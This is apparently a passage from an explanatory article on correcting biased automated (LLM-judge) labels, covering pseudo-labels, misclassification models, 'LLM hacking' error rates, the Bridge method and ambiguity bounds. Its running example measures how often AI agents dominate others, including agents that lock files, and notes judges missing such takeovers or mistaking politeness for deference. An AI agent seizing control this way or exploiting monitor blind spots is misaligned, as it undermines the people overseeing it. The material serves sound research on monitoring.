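Suppose people label one in 20 of the messages that the judge didn't flag. If the prediction for one of these is 0 and the human label is 1, its pseudo-label is 0 + 1 ÷ (1/20), or 20. The value is so large because the message also represents similar messages that nobody checked. If the researcher repeated the sampling many times, the message would get a 20 one time in 20 and a 0 otherwise, which averages to the human label of 1. The average equals the human label however biased the predictions are, as long as the researcher knows every message's chance of selection and none of the chances is zero. The pseudo-labels then replace the judge's labels in the regression.

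In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, automated labels were 90% accurate, yet 95% confidence intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested a correction that combines automated labels with human ones, using it to estimate how common each category was in real collections of texts. On a two-category task named "Power", the estimate from a 2023 language model's raw labels was off by 26.6 percentage points. With 100 human labels, the correction reduced the average bias to 0.1 points. But the typical error of a single estimate was 4.9 points, compared with 5.0 for the 100 human labels alone, so adding the model's labels barely improved accuracy.

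Another approach is to model the judge's errors explicitly. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) uses human-labelled examples to estimate the probability that a classifier flags a text, given the text's true label and other known facts about it. For a text without a human label, the method weights both possible true labels by their probabilities. To correct dominance scores, the known facts would have to include which agent wrote the message. The method would then estimate separate error rates for the blunt and the polite agent, whereas a model without that information would preserve the false gap between them.

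Their main example shows why overall accuracy isn't enough. The toxicity classifier Perspective was 92% accurate on 448,000 comments from news sites, but it wrongly flagged comments more often if they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression using its labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared with human labels. In one of their simulations, errors that depended on the outcome reversed the sign of an estimated effect.

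Misclassification models can also correct the labels when dominance is the explanation rather than the outcome, for example when researchers ask whether teams with a dominating agent finish fewer projects. The version of design-based supervised learning described above handles only outcomes. But misclassification models depend on the researcher describing the errors correctly, so a random sample from each agent seems safer for comparing how often agents dominate.

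### How often do the conclusions change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often automated labels lead to wrong findings. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science research, using several reasonable prompts for each task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. Whether one model dominates more often than another is the same kind of question.

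A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels led to a different result from the human labels. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and a significant difference in the opposite direction in another 4%. The overall error rate, which gives equal weight to cases with and without a real difference, was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest, close to the 53% for random labels. Rates of opposite-direction results ranged from 4% to 16%.

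These figures assume that a researcher picks a reasonable prompt without looking at the results. Someone who tried every combination of model and prompt could have reversed the direction of 68% of the real differences. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. In a dominance study, this would stop a researcher from testing five judges and publishing only the results from the one that ranks a favoured model as least domineering.

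The error rates may overstate the problem. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. Some of the "wrong" conclusions are also just results that moved across the 5% significance threshold, near which errors were most common. But Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which human annotators disagreed, which probably made the task easier than labelling ordinary messages.

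The study found no significant link between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This is weak evidence, because most of the tasks with a known alpha had an alpha of exactly 1 after the disputed texts were removed. The individual cases are more convincing. On one task, labels with an F1 of 93% still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee reliable conclusions either.

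Without a correction, combining human and automated labels led to false positives in 30% to 38% of cases. Design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced this, but they raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. In the example with the two agents, a real gap of 3 points would probably have gone unnoticed after the correction. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the lowest overall error rate, about 20%. This seems to conflict with the claim in *PPI++* that tuning is essentially never worse than using human labels alone, though Baumann and colleagues tested different corrections, and some of their models were weak.

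### Which features mislead the judge?

A correction to a rate shows how far the judge is off, but not why. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a method called Bridge that tries to explain the difference. It assumes that human and judge both respond to the same underlying quality of a text, but that other features also influence the judge:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

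A score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. The feature could be length, sentiment or, for dominance, politeness. Researchers estimate β and γ from a small set of human labels and can test whether γ differs from zero. If the test finds no difference, there is no evidence that the feature affects the judge differently from people.

Suppose β is 1 and γ is −1.5 for polite messages, and the judge gives a polite request a 30% chance of being a control attempt. On the underlying scale, 30% is −0.85. Subtracting γ gives 0.65, which converts back to a 66% chance if people and the judge use the same cut-off. On two benchmarks with six judges, Bridge brought the judges' ratings closer to human ones.

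Bridge would help researchers find out whether a dominance judge confuses courtesy with deference. But it can adjust only for features that researchers think to include, and it can't add information the judge never had. If nobody records whether an agent locked a file, no value of γ will recover the missed takeovers. Its adjustments are also relative to human coders, so if they overlook polite orders as often as the judge does, γ will be zero.

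### Messages with more than one defensible label

All these methods assume that each message has one correct human label. Nakamura and colleagues drop this assumption for ambiguous texts and calculate a range for each rate. The lower bound counts every ambiguous message as not dominating, and the upper bound counts every one as dominating. If 150 of an agent's 1,000 messages clearly dominate and another 100 are ambiguous, its rate is between 15% and 25%. If a second agent's range is 22% to 26%, the data don't show which one dominates more.

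To avoid reviewing every message, researchers can use disagreement among several language models to guess which ones are ambiguous, then correct the guess with a random sample that people review. The arithmetic is the same as for pseudo-labels. If the models disagree about 8% of messages, but reviewers find that 12% are ambiguous, the range should be about 12 points wide. Nakamura and colleagues advise reviewers to call a message ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another reasonable label, because missing an ambiguous message makes the range too narrow, while including a clear one only makes it wider. The basic version also assumes that the labels of all the clear messages are correct.

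For rare categories, the range can be too wide to be much use. In the diplomats' interviews, treating the 15 texts the coders disagreed on as ambiguous gives a range from 4% or less to as much as 19%. Nakamura and colleagues therefore present the bounds as a complement to a clearer codebook, not a substitute.

### A corrected rate is not a corrected label

Corrections that use human labels as their standard recover the result the coders would have reached by labelling every message. Egami and colleagues list the need for accurate human labels as a limitation of their method. Suppose 20% of agent A's messages are dominating, all of them orders. Agent B dominates in 25% of its messages, 10% by giving orders and 15% by announcing that it has locked files. If the coders see only the chat and label the announcements as status reports, the corrected rates will be 20% for A and 10% for B. The ranking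 is then reversed, even though the correction worked perfectly. Labelling more messages under the same conditions would narrow the confidence interval for B's rate without bringing the estimate closer to 25%.

Prediction-powered inference can correct the estimated total of dominating messages, but it can't show which individual labels are wrong. Of the polite agent's 10,000 messages, 2,000 are dominating. The judge flags about 956 messages, of which 600 are dominating, and misses the other 1,400 dominating messages. The correction can bring the estimated total to about 2,000, but 37% of the flags are still false alarms, so it doesn't help an operator who suspends the agent over a single flag.
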